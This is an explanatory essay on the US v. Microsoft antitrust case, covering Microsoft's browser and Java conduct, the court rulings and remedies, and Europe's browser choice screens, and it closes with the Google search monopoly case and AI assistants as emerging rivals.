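Microsoft also prohibited computer makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon. They could add Navigator, but many did not want two browsers on one machine because confused beginners would call for help, and three calls could wipe out the profit on a computer. The rule therefore helped keep Navigator off new machines. Microsoft answered that some makers installed several browsers and noticed no confusion. The appeals court gave more weight to other makers' testimony and to Microsoft's own statement in a presentation that a single icon would be "less confusing for endusers". The court again rejected Microsoft's copyright and consistency arguments.

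Compaq, which sold more Windows computers than any other maker, tested the rule. In late 1995 or early 1996 it began shipping its Presario computers with an icon for Navigator and none for Internet Explorer. On 31 May 1996 Microsoft threatened to cancel Compaq's Windows licence. Compaq's executives thought the company could not last long without Windows, and in June they put the Internet Explorer icon back.

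IBM had already learned how much PC makers depended on Microsoft. In July 1995 IBM announced that it would promote its own office programs. Microsoft then broke off talks over IBM's Windows 95 licence, citing an audit of past payments, and IBM got the licence fifteen minutes before the launch event. In a complaint to Microsoft in March 1997, Hewlett-Packard said it would have chosen another supplier if one had existed.

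### Building the browser into Windows

In December 1996 and January 1997, James Allchin, a senior Microsoft executive, argued to colleagues that the company was wasting its biggest advantage by treating Internet Explorer as an add-on. Market studies soon supported him, and after one of them an employee wrote that Microsoft would struggle to win users from Netscape "on the merits of IE 4 alone". The trial judge found that Microsoft delayed Windows 98 so that it could ship with Internet Explorer 4.0 built in, although computer makers wanted the system, which supported new hardware, in time for the holidays.

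The courts examined three design decisions. Microsoft left Internet Explorer off the list of programs that a Windows 98 user could uninstall, although it had been on the list in Windows 95. Microsoft also put browsing code in the same files as code that Windows needed to run, so deleting those files would cripple the system. And in some situations Windows 98 opened Internet Explorer even if the user had chosen a different browser.

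The appeals court said judges should be very sceptical of claims that a new design harms competition, because the threat of liability discourages innovation. It still held the first two decisions illegal, because Microsoft had described the benefits of integration only in general terms and gave no reason for either one. Microsoft did give reasons for overriding the user's choice of browser. For example, the Windows 98 help system needed technology that Navigator did not support. Microsoft won on this practice more because the government offered no rebuttal on appeal than because of the feature's merits. The trial judge thought the feature had confused users and exposed them to security risks.

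### Deals with internet providers, software firms and Apple

Microsoft gave internet providers its browser free, along with a kit for adding their own branding, and paid some of them a bounty for each customer who switched. The trial judge ruled that all of this was illegal. The appeals court disagreed, because competition is supposed to produce attractive prices. A price can be illegally low in rare cases, but the government did not argue on appeal that Microsoft's was.

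But the court rejected the exclusive terms in Microsoft's contracts with internet providers. In return for a place on the Windows desktop, providers agreed to promote only Internet Explorer and to keep Navigator below a fixed share of the software they sent out, typically 25 percent. AOL, the largest provider, could supply another browser only if a customer asked, and to no more than 15 percent of its subscribers. Microsoft had exclusive deals with fourteen of the top fifteen providers in North America. Its only explanation was that it wanted developers to keep using its APIs. The court said this aim was lawful but did not benefit competition, so it could not justify exclusive contracts.

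Microsoft had a better legal argument. The trial judge had rejected a separate claim about exclusive contracts because Netscape could still reach every customer by post or download. Exclusive contracts usually break that part of the law only if they close off about 40 or 50 percent of a market, and Microsoft argued that the same standard should protect it here. The appeals court held that a monopolist's exclusive contracts can break the law on monopolisation even if they close off less, because a smaller share may be enough to keep a young rival from reaching the size it needs.

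Dozens of software firms promised to make Internet Explorer the default in their programs in exchange for technical help and early copies of Windows. Microsoft offered no justification for the exclusive terms, and the court held them illegal. The court allowed similar deals with websites, because the trial judge had found too little evidence that they reduced the use of Navigator.

Microsoft had unusual power over Apple in 1997. Apple's business was in steep decline, and 90 percent of Mac users who ran a suite of office programs used Microsoft's. If Microsoft had stopped updating Mac Office, many customers and investors would have taken it as the end of Apple. Someone at Microsoft wrote in an internal message that "we can use Office as a club". That June, Bill Gates called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation of Mac Office. Within a month the companies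 agreed that Microsoft would keep updating it for at least five years. In return, Apple would make Internet Explorer its default browser, leave Navigator out of the standard installation and keep rival browser icons off the desktop.

The trial judge pointed out that the deal with Apple could not have increased demand for Windows. It made sense as a way to stop Navigator from being the browser that worked everywhere, because each Mac user who ran Navigator gave developers another reason to write for that browser. Microsoft replied only that the browser terms were part of a wider agreement. The appeals court called this irrelevant and held the exclusive terms illegal.

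### Java

A Java program needs a "virtual machine", software that translates it into instructions for the operating system. Microsoft wrote one for Windows that ran programs faster than Sun's but was incompatible with it. The trial judge found Microsoft liable for this. The appeals court reversed that ruling because a monopolist may make a product that does not work with a rival's, and Microsoft's version had a real advantage in speed.

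Microsoft also gave software firms technical help on condition that they made its virtual machine the default. The court held that condition illegal, and Microsoft gave no justification for it. The court also held that Microsoft had illegally deceived Java programmers about the tools it supplied to them. Microsoft let them believe that these tools produced programs for any system, but some of the commands worked only on Windows. One employee hoped in an email that people would use the tools "without ever realizing they are building win32-only java apps", meaning programs that run only on Windows. A strategy document listed the goal "Kill cross-platform Java". Microsoft offered no competitive reason for the deception.

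Intel, which made the processors in most Windows computers, had its own fast Java virtual machine that followed Sun's standard. Microsoft warned that it would stop distributing Intel's technologies with Windows if Intel kept helping Sun with multimedia software. Gates also wrote that he would gladly drop support for a technology from Intel's competitor AMD if Intel backed off Java. Intel gave in during 1997. Microsoft described its threats as "advice", but the court held them illegal. Under the court's rulings, Microsoft could build a better Java that ran only on Windows, as long as it did not mislead programmers about it or threaten a company that supported Sun's version.

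### A rival that might have failed

The trial judge had found too little evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to Windows if Microsoft had left them alone. Microsoft argued that this finding defeated the whole case, because it could not have kept its monopoly by suppressing products that posed no serious threat to it.

The appeals court replied that the government had to show that shutting out young rivals is the kind of conduct that can reasonably help a monopoly last, and that Navigator and Java were plausible threats at the time. It did not have to prove that Navigator would have succeeded. The court thought that requiring the government to reconstruct what would have happened would encourage monopolists to take "more and earlier anticompetitive action", while their rivals were still unproven. Microsoft's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that by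 the middle of 1995 a company like Netscape could be "clearly a potentially lethal competitor to Windows".

The judges admitted that their test was "rather edentulous", or toothless. Under it, a court can condemn a company for acts against a rival that would have collapsed anyway. That risk is tolerable when the acts don't benefit users, because nothing is lost by stopping them. The court also limited the risk by requiring proof of harm and considering the justification for each practice. The risk is much greater when the penalty is severe, so the court wanted stronger evidence of cause and effect before any judge broke up the company.

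### Why the court did not condemn software tying outright

Tying means offering one product only together with another. Courts treat some ties as illegal "per se", without asking whether they have benefits. This rule applies only if the seller has market power, the two products are separate, buyers have no choice but to take both, and the tie affects a substantial amount of trade. The trial judge had ruled the bundling of Internet Explorer illegal on this basis.

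Microsoft's main defence was that Windows and its browser were one product. The Supreme Court had considered a similar question in 1984, when a hospital required surgical patients to use a particular firm of anaesthetists. The Court asked whether patients and surgeons wanted to choose an anaesthetist separately, and how other hospitals arranged anaesthesia. By that test a browser looked like a separate product. Many companies wanted the same browser on all their computers, whatever the operating system, and other sellers of operating systems let customers leave out the browser or remove it.

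Microsoft answered that the test is backward-looking. Before anyone combines two products, people have to buy them separately, so the first company to combine them will always appear to be tying. The appeals court thought this was a fair point and gave the example of the first car with a built-in starter motor. It also noted that nearly all sellers of operating systems included a browser, even those with no monopoly to protect, which suggests that bundling has advantages. For instance, if every copy of Windows has the same browsing APIs, developers can rely on them and don't have to ship their own. The seller had not physically merged the two products in any of the Supreme Court's earlier tying cases.

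The court therefore sent the claim back for a new hearing under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits of a tie against its harm. It limited its decision to software that serves as a platform for other companies' programs, and it did not find that Microsoft's integration was good for users. The caution seems justified, because a flat prohibition would have made it risky for a leading platform to add any feature that another company already sold.

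The government would have struggled at the new hearing. It had to show harm in the market for browsers, which it had never properly defined. The same failure had already defeated its claim that Microsoft tried to monopolise browsers. The plaintiffs had not shown what would stop a new browser from entering the market, and the court saw no proof that people were more attached to their browser than to a brand of cereal. The case settled before any court applied the rule of reason to Windows. But the tying decision helped Microsoft less than it might seem, because the court had already held that some of the same practices, such as preventing removal of the browser, were illegal monopolisation.

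### A decree written before the browser

The Justice Department had first sued Microsoft in July 1994, over its licensing terms, and the two sides settled on a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The decree, which took effect in 1995, barred Microsoft from requiring Windows licensees to take another product, but allowed it to develop "integrated products". In the autumn of 1994 Microsoft planned to include basic internet connections in Windows 95 but no browser, so the parties had little reason to decide whether a browser would count as one.

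In October 1997 the Justice Department asked a court to hold Microsoft in contempt for requiring computer makers to take Internet Explorer with Windows 95. The department won a preliminary order but lost on appeal in the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Microsoft Corp* (1998), which held that the bundle did not breach Microsoft's consent decree. The judges reasoned that Microsoft could add a feature if the combination gave users an advantage they could not get before. A lawyer writing on FindLaw that year objected that the Supreme Court defines products by what buyers want, not by how they work together. The 1998 ruling did not decide whether the bundle broke antitrust law. In 2001 seven judges of the same court said the earlier opinion was inconsistent with antitrust law to the extent that it said judges could not assess "high-tech product design".

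The department filed its new suit five weeks before it lost the old one, and the new suit did not depend on the decree. The trial judge limited each side to twelve main witnesses, took their direct testimony in writing and opened the trial five months after the complaint, but the market still changed faster than the case moved.

| Date | In court | In the market |
|---|---|---|
| July 1994 | First suit, over licensing terms | Netscape will release Navigator five months later |
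| Oct 1997 | The government alleges a breach of the decree | Internet Explorer 4.0 is about to match Navigator in reviews |
| 18 May 1998 | New antitrust suit | Windows 98 goes on sale the next month with the browser built in |
| 23 June 1998 | Microsoft wins the decree case over Windows 95 | Windows 98 is replacing Windows 95 |
| Oct 1998 | The trial opens | AOL agrees to buy Netscape the next month |
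| Nov 1999 | Findings of fact | AOL has owned Netscape since March |
| June 2001 | Appeals court ruling | The first disputed act is more than six years old |

AOL bought Netscape, the company that made Navigator, even though it was among the providers that had agreed not to promote the browser.

### Objections to the case

Some critics of the case say that a built-in browser was good for users. The trial judge accepted that most consumers benefited from getting a browser with Windows at no extra charge, but he found no benefit in preventing them from removing it. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who testified for the government, had written a program that removed web browsing from Windows 98. The program made Windows slightly faster and cut its memory use by about 20 percent.

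Microsoft showed in court that after running Felten's program, a user could still start browsing in ways Felten had not known about, and that the program seemed to cause faults. The judge gave this little weight, because Microsoft had run its demonstrations on computers with other software installed and knew its own undocumented features better than any outsider. The best argument for integration was that developers could count on the browsing APIs. Since uninstalling Internet Explorer left those APIs in place, Microsoft could have let users remove the browser without taking this benefit away from developers.

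The view that Internet Explorer won on quality is harder to dismiss. Gates argued this in Microsoft's reply to the findings of fact, saying that the company's products were popular because it had innovated to meet customers' needs. In 1995, the browser's first version was plainly worse than Navigator. Reviewers praised version 3.0 in late 1996, and some rated it as highly as Navigator. After version 4.0 came out in late 1997, about as many reviewers preferred it as preferred Navigator.

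The figures suggest that users were slow to respond to the reviews. Navigator had more than 70 percent of the market in the summer of 1995. On 2 January 1997, months after the praise for version 3.0, Allchin wrote in an email to a colleague that Netscape had 80 percent and Microsoft below 20. In the summer of 1997 Paul Maritz, a Microsoft senior vice president, wrote that "getting browser share up to 50% (or more) is still the major goal". These are executives' round numbers, written to win internal arguments, and people may take a while to try a better product. But Microsoft's staff had studied the market closely, and they did not expect quality alone to win enough users.

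The objection is still partly right. The appeals court's ruling did not make it illegal for Microsoft to improve Internet Explorer or give it away, and both must have drawn customers away from Netscape. The courts never worked out how much of Netscape's decline came from these lawful methods and how much from the illegal ones. They did not have to, because the government only needed to show that the illegal acts could reasonably have helped Windows keep its monopoly.

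Microsoft also argued that leadership in software is temporary, so courts should hesitate to call any software company a monopolist. Scholars disagreed about this at the time, and the appeals court cited both sides. Steven Salop and Craig Romaine argued for closer scrutiny of companies in markets where each new user makes a product more valuable, while Ronald Cass and Keith Hylton thought that durable monopolies in such markets might encourage innovation. The court avoided the dispute by looking at the next few years, in which nobody expected anything to replace Windows. That was long enough for a monopoly to do a lot of damage to a company as young as Netscape.

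Critics are right that the case came too late to help Netscape. The court answered that a late ruling still tells other companies what the law allows, and that the threat of private lawsuits for damages deters them from testing its limits. The government asked for a preliminary injunction in May 1998, which could have stopped some of the conduct while the case continued, but the trial judge combined that request with the full trial. Even an immediate order would have come after Internet Explorer had caught up in reviews and Microsoft had signed its exclusive deals with the internet providers and Apple. To protect Netscape while it still had most of the market, the government would have had to act in 1996, when it had much less evidence of what Microsoft was doing.

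## Break-up, conduct rules and browser choice screens

When the appeals court ruled in June 2001, AOL had owned Netscape for two years, and no order could restore Navigator's 1995 market position. A remedy could still stop Microsoft from treating the next threat to Windows the same way. In the United States, one judge tried to split the company and another imposed rules on its conduct. In Europe, Microsoft had to ask users which browser they wanted.

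### The order to split the company

On 7 June 2000, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Microsoft to split into two companies. Under his *Final Judgment* (2000), one would keep Windows and Microsoft's other operating systems, and the other would take everything else, including Office, the MSN online service and Internet Explorer. It would have been the largest court-initiated breakup since that of the telephone company AT&T in 1984, according to CNNMoney's *Judge orders Microsoft split* (2000).

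The design of the break-up suited the government's theory of the case. A company that owns both Windows and Office has a reason not to sell Office for a competing operating system, because doing so would help that system attract users. A separate owner of Office would want customers on every system. It would also own Internet Explorer, and could turn it into the kind of platform Netscape had hoped Navigator would become.

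Jackson tried to keep the two companies separate. His order barred them for ten years from merging, forming a joint venture, or offering each other better prices or earlier technical information than they gave to outsiders. No present or former employee with more than 5 percent of Microsoft's voting stock could own shares in both. The Windows company could keep distributing the existing browser but could not develop its own version.

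The order also contained conduct rules for the period before the split and up to three years after it. One rule required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows from which computer makers could remove access to a bundled program such as the browser. A maker that did so would get a discount in proportion to the program's size in bytes. If Windows cost the maker $60 and the browser was 5 percent of the size of Windows, the discount would be at least $3. However, a program's size is a poor measure of its value, and Microsoft could have reduced the discount by moving browser code into Windows.

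The D.C. Circuit cancelled the whole order a year later. Jackson had refused to hold a hearing on the remedy, although Microsoft offered 23 witnesses on questions such as whether a split was feasible and how it would affect software prices. He believed that only "actual experience" could settle those disputes. The appeals court ruled that disputes over predictions are still disputes of fact, which a company has a right to contest in court. Jackson had also explained his remedy in just four paragraphs, without saying how it would restore competition. One of his reasons was that the government had won and so deserved some say in the remedy. He had also designed the order for three violations, and the appeals court upheld only one of them.

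A new hearing and a longer opinion could have fixed most of these faults, but the court also raised two doubts that would have been harder to overcome. First, judges had mostly broken up companies that had grown by buying others, and these could often be split along the boundaries of the original companies. Microsoft said it had always been one company, with a single sales force and a single research organisation, so a split might mean duplicating every department. Second, the courts had only inferred that Microsoft's illegal acts had preserved its monopoly.

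Jackson had meanwhile damaged his position by giving secret interviews to reporters, starting in September 1999, before he had issued any findings. In February 2000 he told them he was unsure he was competent to restructure the company. He later explained his change of mind with a story about a trainer who hits a mule with a plank to get its attention. The appeals court called his breaches of judicial ethics "deliberate, repeated, egregious, and flagrant". The case went to another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, but no court heard the full evidence for and against a break-up.

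### The 2002 decree

The Justice Department, by then under President George W. Bush, negotiated a settlement that kept Microsoft as one company. Nine states joined the settlement, while nine others sought stricter terms. Katz and Rogerson (2009), in *The Applications Barrier to Entry and Its Implications for the Microsoft Remedies*, recall that a former Clinton official accused the department of "taking a dive". Judge Kollar-Kotelly heard 32 days of evidence on the remedy, and in November 2002 she entered judgments that largely followed the settlement.

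Most of the rules answered a particular practice from the trial.

| Microsoft's practice in the 1990s | Rule in the decree |
|---|---|
| Threats to computer makers that favoured competing software | No retaliation, and uniform Windows licence terms for the largest makers |
| A ban on changing what a customer saw when first starting a computer | Makers may add their own offer of an internet provider |
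| No way to remove Internet Explorer | Makers and users may disable access to Microsoft's middleware and choose another default |
| Exclusive deals with internet providers and software firms | No exclusive deals |
| Holding back an API that Netscape needed | Microsoft must publish the APIs that its own middleware uses |

A computer maker could now hide the browser, but the browsing code stayed in Windows, where other developers could still rely on it.

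Section III.E of the decree, which had no counterpart in the trial, concerned servers, the shared machines that store files and check passwords for an office's Windows computers. Microsoft's server software exchanged messages with those computers using communications protocols (agreed message formats) that outsiders did not fully know. The decree required Microsoft to document and license the protocols so that other companies' servers could work with Windows as well as Microsoft's did. Kollar-Kotelly thought that computing was moving onto networks and that server software might one day threaten Windows as Navigator had. She called the rule the "most forward-looking" part of the remedy.

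### The technical committee and the late documents

Judges cannot easily tell whether thousands of pages about network messages are accurate, so the settlement created a technical committee of three people with a staff of engineers. The engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them. For each error or gap they found, they filed a "technical documentation issue", which Microsoft had to resolve. At first, the states that had rejected the settlement opposed having such a committee, but they later hired their own expert to work with it.

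In 2002 everyone expected usable documents by February 2003 at the latest.

| Date | Progress |
|---|---|
| Nov 2002 | The decree begins, with a term of five years |
| Feb 2003 | Latest date on which the parties expected the documents |
| 2006 | Microsoft agrees to two more years of Section III.E, to November 2009, while it rewrites the documents |
| Jan 2008 | Kollar-Kotelly extends most of the other rules to the same date |
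| Apr 2009 | Microsoft agrees to at least 18 more months |
| Dec 2010 | 6,018 issues are active, many times the previous peak |
| May 2011 | The decree expires |

In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2008), the judge blamed Microsoft for an "inexcusable delay". She saw no reason why the company could not have produced good documents from the start with enough people on the work. But she also praised its cooperation and said that extending the decree was not a punishment. The rules were meant to work together, and they could not do so while one of them had not been put into practice. Some of the states had asked her to extend the decree to 2012, while the Justice Department had argued that everything except the protocol rule should lapse.

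William Page, a legal scholar who studied the programme with Jeff Childers, blamed the task itself. Page (2009), in *Section 2 Symposium*, objects that no court had found Microsoft's secrecy about its protocols illegal, and that the company had never documented most of them for its own use. The documents ran to more than 25,000 pages, and dozens of engineers looking for faults in them would always find some. Microsoft said it knew of no licensee whose product had failed because of those faults, and nobody contradicted it. Page would have held Microsoft to the standard of a company that wants others to use its technology, which finds out what its customers need, sets a release date and fixes the remaining errors afterwards. The official who monitored Microsoft's similar duties in Europe had accepted roughly that standard, and declared the company compliant once a developer could base a project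 on the documents.

The judge's explanation fits the years before 2008, when Microsoft had to discard its first documents and start again, but Page's fits the end of the programme better. The committee had agreed to file no new issues after 1 January 2011, and in December 2010 it filed far more than anyone expected. The documents had not become worse, so the number of open issues partly reflected how hard the engineers were looking. According to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft’s Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011), only 34 issues remained by late April outside one subject area, where the committee was rewriting the documents itself.

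By then more than 400 people were working on the documents for Microsoft, including about 223 product engineers and managers. People had downloaded protocol documents more than 574,000 times since the company put them online free of charge in 2008. But only 49 companies had licensed the related patents, and 24 of them were selling products. Some protocols needed no licence, so the number of users was probably higher. Even so, judging by these figures, makers of server software seem to have benefited modestly. Page had concluded in 2009 that the rule had done little to protect a new challenger to Windows.

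The committee worked better than the rule it spent most of its time on. Kollar-Kotelly called the committee one of the most successful aspects of the decree. It provided the government with engineers who could argue with Microsoft's, and the two sides settled their technical disputes without asking her to rule on each one.

### Europe's choice screen and the missing update

The European Commission's browser case began with a 2007 complaint from Opera, a Norwegian browser maker. In the settlement of December 2009, Microsoft promised to show European Windows users a browser choice screen until 2014, and it introduced the screen as a pop-up window in March 2010. Users no longer had to know about other browsers or look for one to replace Internet Explorer.

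The screen then disappeared from some computers because Microsoft left it out of Service Pack 1, a large update to Windows 7, and did not restore it for 14 months. According to the European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2013), 15 million users missed the screen between May 2011 and July 2012. Microsoft blamed a "technical error", according to RNZ's *Microsoft fined 561m euros* (2013).

In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, or about €37 for each user who had missed the screen. *EU fines Microsoft $733M for breaking browser pact* (Sterling, 2013) reports that this was the first time the Commission had fined a company for breaking a settlement of this kind. The fine was 1.02 percent of Microsoft's yearly revenue, according to the law firm Jones Day's *Antitrust Alert* (2013). The Commission had taken into account that Microsoft admitted the fault and helped with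 the investigation. Jones Day still thought the penalty inflexible because the Commission punishes careless and deliberate breaches alike. Treating them alike has a practical advantage, because outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had removed a screen on purpose.

The fine shows how seriously the Commission took the promise, but not whether the screen changed which browsers people used. If it did, Internet Explorer should have kept more users among the 15 million people who missed the screen than among similar Europeans who saw it. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, writes in *Beyond Choice Screens* that Microsoft's screen and a later one from Google had a "very limited effect" in its experience. Mozilla would gain from stronger rules, so it has a reason to call the old ones weak. But it was also one of the companies the screens should have helped, so it would have noticed a large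 gain.

### The Digital Markets Act and Mozilla's experiment

Google introduced its own choice screens on Android phones in 2019, after losing a European competition case. The browser screen had several faults. It put the browsers already on the phone at the top and marked the others as needing installation. It appeared only when a user opened Google's app store, probably to look for something else, and it did not make the chosen browser the default.

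The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which has applied in full since 2024, sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms. Article 6(3) requires a gatekeeper to let users easily change the default browser, search engine or virtual assistant, and to prompt them to choose from a list of the main providers when they first use the gatekeeper's own product. The Commission no longer has to investigate a company and negotiate a settlement before users see a choice screen. But the article leaves much of the screen's design to the gatekeeper, which has an interest in what users choose.

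Akesson, Luca and colleagues (2023), in *Can browser choice screens be effective*, tested how much the design of a choice screen matters. Mozilla commissioned and funded the study, and two of the four authors worked there. The team registered its main analyses in advance, and publication did not depend on the results.

About 12,000 people in Germany, Spain and Poland used their own phone or computer to set up a realistic simulation of a new device. The simulated device was a Samsung phone for Android users and an HP desktop for Windows users. A control group saw no choice screen and received Samsung Internet or Microsoft's Edge as the default browser. Everyone else saw one of four choice screens, assigned at random. "More information" in the table means that the screen explained what a default browser is and showed each browser's description, star rating and number of reviews.

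| Screen | Samsung Internet or Edge | Chrome | Firefox | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 browsers, little information, during set-up | 11% | 62% | 20% | 3.2% |
| 12 browsers, more information, during set-up | 11% | 59% | 20% | 4.4% |
| 5 browsers, more information, during set-up | 11% | 60% | 22% | 5.1% |
| 5 browsers, more information, on first opening the browser | 19% | 54% | 20% | 4.9% |

Timing had the largest effect. The last two groups saw the same screen, but people who saw it when they first opened the pre-installed browser were much more likely to choose that browser. They had just clicked on its icon, which may have nudged them towards it. Article 6(3) requires a prompt at first use, so its wording favours the timing that most helped the pre-installed browser. Mozilla's interest is unlikely to explain this result, because the pre-installed browser took users mostly from Chrome,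 and Firefox's share did not change significantly.

The authors also varied the order of the four leading browsers at random.

| Browser | Share when listed first | Fall when listed fourth | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 63% | 7.1 points | 11% |
| Samsung Internet or Edge | 17% | 6.3 points | 38% |
| Firefox | 23% | 3.8 points | 16% |
| Opera | 5.2% | 1.3 points | 26% |

Order mattered more on phones, where the browsers appeared in a vertical list, than on computers, where they appeared in rows. Samsung Internet fell from 15 to 7.5 percent on Android, while Edge fell from 19 to 14 percent on Windows. A gatekeeper would therefore gain several percentage points just by always listing its own browser first. A rule requiring a random order prevents this, and regulators can easily check compliance.

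The results gave little support to objections that choice screens waste people's time. The screens did not significantly lengthen set-up, and 98 percent of participants wanted to see one.

The effect on competition was smaller. People who saw a screen were 13 percent less likely than the control group to expect to be using a browser from Google, Microsoft or Samsung six months later, but around 60 percent of them chose Chrome. On a device that comes with another company's browser, a choice screen mostly helps Google, which is also a gatekeeper. A regulator who wants people to get the browser they prefer could call this a success, but it would disappoint one who hopes to help small browser makers. According to the study, market shares would not change greatly.

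Other findings need more caution. Of those who chose a browser from a screen, 98 percent expected to keep it, compared with 49 percent of the control group. These were predictions about an imaginary device, made minutes after the choice, with no saved passwords to move and no pop-ups urging people to switch back. British figures cited by Akesson and colleagues suggest that defaults vary greatly in strength in practice. Only about a quarter of Samsung owners keep Samsung Internet as their default, perhaps because Chrome also comes installed. On iPhones, about 10 percent of users install and use a browser other than Apple's Safari. The default therefore appears strongest on the iPhone, which the experiment did not simulate.

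To measure the Act's effects since 2024, researchers would have to follow people who saw a choice screen on a real phone and record which browser they use months later. Download counts are not enough, since a person can install a new browser and go back to the old one within a day. Total market shares reflect the effects slowly because they include everyone who has not yet seen a screen. Comparing new phones in the European Union with the same models in a country without the screens would separate the effect of the law from the effect of better browsers.

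### The dispute over what the American case achieved

When the decree expired in May 2011, the U.S. Department of Justice said that Microsoft no longer dominated the computer industry and that people had more choice in nearly every kind of desktop middleware. It also credited the decree with helping to create the conditions in which cloud computing and mobile devices could develop. Four days later, a Baltimore Sun opinion article, *As Antitrust Case Ends, Microsoft Is Victorious In Defeat* (2011), called the remedy a failure because Microsoft had as much power over PC operating systems as it had in 1998.

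The two verdicts rest on different measures. The article uses Windows' share of personal computers, which had barely changed. Katz and Rogerson put it at more than 90 percent in 2009 and quote an analyst's estimate that 70 to 80 percent of a typical company's programs still required Windows. The department uses middleware, where market shares had changed more. Firefox had about 15 percent of the browser market by then, against 80 percent for Internet Explorer. The decree was supposed to protect the chance of competition, so a high share for Windows does not prove that it failed. But no serious challenger emerged on the PC in nine years, so that chance was worth less than the decree's drafters had hoped.

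Those who credit the case with more than this point out that Microsoft did not use its browser, or its contracts with computer makers, to push people towards its own search engine, much as it had pushed them away from Navigator. It had the opportunity, since most people in the middle of the decade reached Google through Internet Explorer. The decree prohibited some of these methods, and executives who had been through the trial may have avoided others. On the day the decree expired, a Microsoft spokesperson said that the experience "has changed us", according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires* (2011). The statement is consistent with this view, but it is weak evidence because companies often say such things.

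In 2006, Google complained that the coming version of Internet Explorer steered people to Microsoft's search engine. The Justice Department decided to take no action, as Redmond Channel Partner's *Judge Agrees to Extend Microsoft Oversight* (2006) reports. This makes the decree look less important, because Google's search engine was already more popular than Microsoft's. It had grown without this protection and kept growing after the department refused it. But Kollar-Kotelly pressed the department to defend its decision. Microsoft knew she was watching, and a judge's close attention may restrain a company even when nobody enforces a rule.

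The competing explanation is that Microsoft lost ground to better products and new devices. Firefox won users even though Internet Explorer came with Windows, which suggests that many of them preferred Firefox. Its developers built it mostly from code Netscape had left behind, so part of Netscape's work outlived the company without help from any court. Phone makers did not need Windows to sell a phone, so Microsoft never had the power over them that it had over Compaq. The department's claim about mobile devices is therefore the weakest part of its case.

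Web applications are harder to assign to either side. Marco Iansiti, who had written an expert report for Microsoft, and Greg Richards argued that programs running in a browser had already weakened the applications barrier. If so, the threat Microsoft had fought in 1995 had arrived. Katz and Rogerson replied that many older programs had not moved to the Web, and that a browser owned by Microsoft was unlikely to unseat Windows. They asked how many developers of new programs would find it cheaper or better to write for middleware than for Windows. Even a clear answer would not show how much of the change the decree caused, and Katz and Rogerson called market conditions a "highly imperfect" measure of the remedy's success.

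Microsoft's internal records from about 2000 to 2007 would be the most direct evidence of whether the case held the company back. The trial uncovered emails that described how to stop Netscape. Similar emails showing that managers dropped a plan to stop Google on legal advice would show that the case had restrained Microsoft. If the records contained no such plans, or managers had rejected them for commercial reasons, the case would deserve less credit.

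We can test the decree's written rules by checking how many computer makers hid Internet Explorer or made another browser the default after 2002. If many did, the rules had opened a route to customers that Microsoft once closed. If few did, Firefox must have reached people in other ways. We can test the choice screen by comparing Europe, where it began in March 2010, with the United States, which had nothing similar. If Internet Explorer declined faster in Europe from that month, that would be evidence that the screen worked, while an equal decline in both places would suggest that people switched because other browsers were better.

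## Antitrust law applied to search and AI assistants

In October 2020 the Justice Department and eleven states sued Google for illegally protecting its monopoly in internet search. A second group of states, led by Colorado, sued separately, and both groups relied on the 2001 Microsoft ruling. At the trial in 2023, no witness described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By September 2025, when Judge Amit Mehta chose a remedy, products like ChatGPT had become the most likely challengers to Google, and he extended part of his order to AI.

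### What Google paid for

People rarely type in a search engine's web address. They use the search box in their browser or on their phone's home screen, and the maker of the browser or phone has usually chosen the engine behind it. In 2021 Google paid browser makers, phone makers and wireless carriers $26.3 billion to be that engine, almost four times all its other search costs combined, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. The department wrote the brief to win an appeal, but it cites the judge's opinions by page.

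Google's contract with Apple became exclusive in 2005. Google worried that Yahoo might replace it in Apple's Safari browser, so it began sharing advertising revenue with Apple in return for being the only preset search engine. In 2009 and 2012 Apple asked to be free to choose another default and still receive the money, and Google refused.

Google had more power over the makers of Android phones, who needed its app store, Google Play. The licence for the store was free, but it required them to put Google's search box on the home screen and preinstall Google's browser, Chrome. They could also add a rival's search box or browser, but only Samsung did. The others thought duplicate apps made a phone worse, much as computer makers in the 1990s didn't want two browsers on one machine.

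About half of American searches went through defaults covered by these contracts. Another fifth came from copies of Chrome that people had downloaded themselves, where Google is also the default.

The contracts brought Google data as well as users. A search engine improves by recording what people search for, which results they click and whether they come back to try another result. Google trained one of its ranking systems on 13 months of such records. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, would have needed more than 17 years to collect as many. Better results attract more users, and their searches bring in more advertising money, which pays for the next default contracts.

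Neeva, a search company founded by a former Google executive, shows how hard it was to enter the search market. It built its own index of the Web and could answer 60 percent of queries without outside help. It closed within four years of launching its search engine, and Mehta blamed this partly on its lack of access to default placements.

### How the judge used the Microsoft ruling

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear beside search results. He followed the same steps as the court in the Microsoft case, considering first whether Google had monopoly power, then whether its conduct harmed competition, and finally whether that conduct was justified.

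The parties disagreed most about whether the contracts were exclusive. Google argued that a contract is not exclusive if the partner can still deal with rivals, and a Safari user could always change the setting or visit Bing. Microsoft's contracts with internet providers had also left rivals some ways to reach users, but the appeals court still condemned those contracts for closing off the most efficient ones, and Mehta applied the same reasoning to defaults.

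He also found that the payments discouraged Apple from competing. Apple had built the capacity to launch a search engine, but doing so would have risked its income from Google. Investors also treated search as a "no fly zone".

Google argues that it won on quality. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Google vice president Mulholland (2026) adds that Apple and Mozilla testified that they feature Google because it gives their users the best results.

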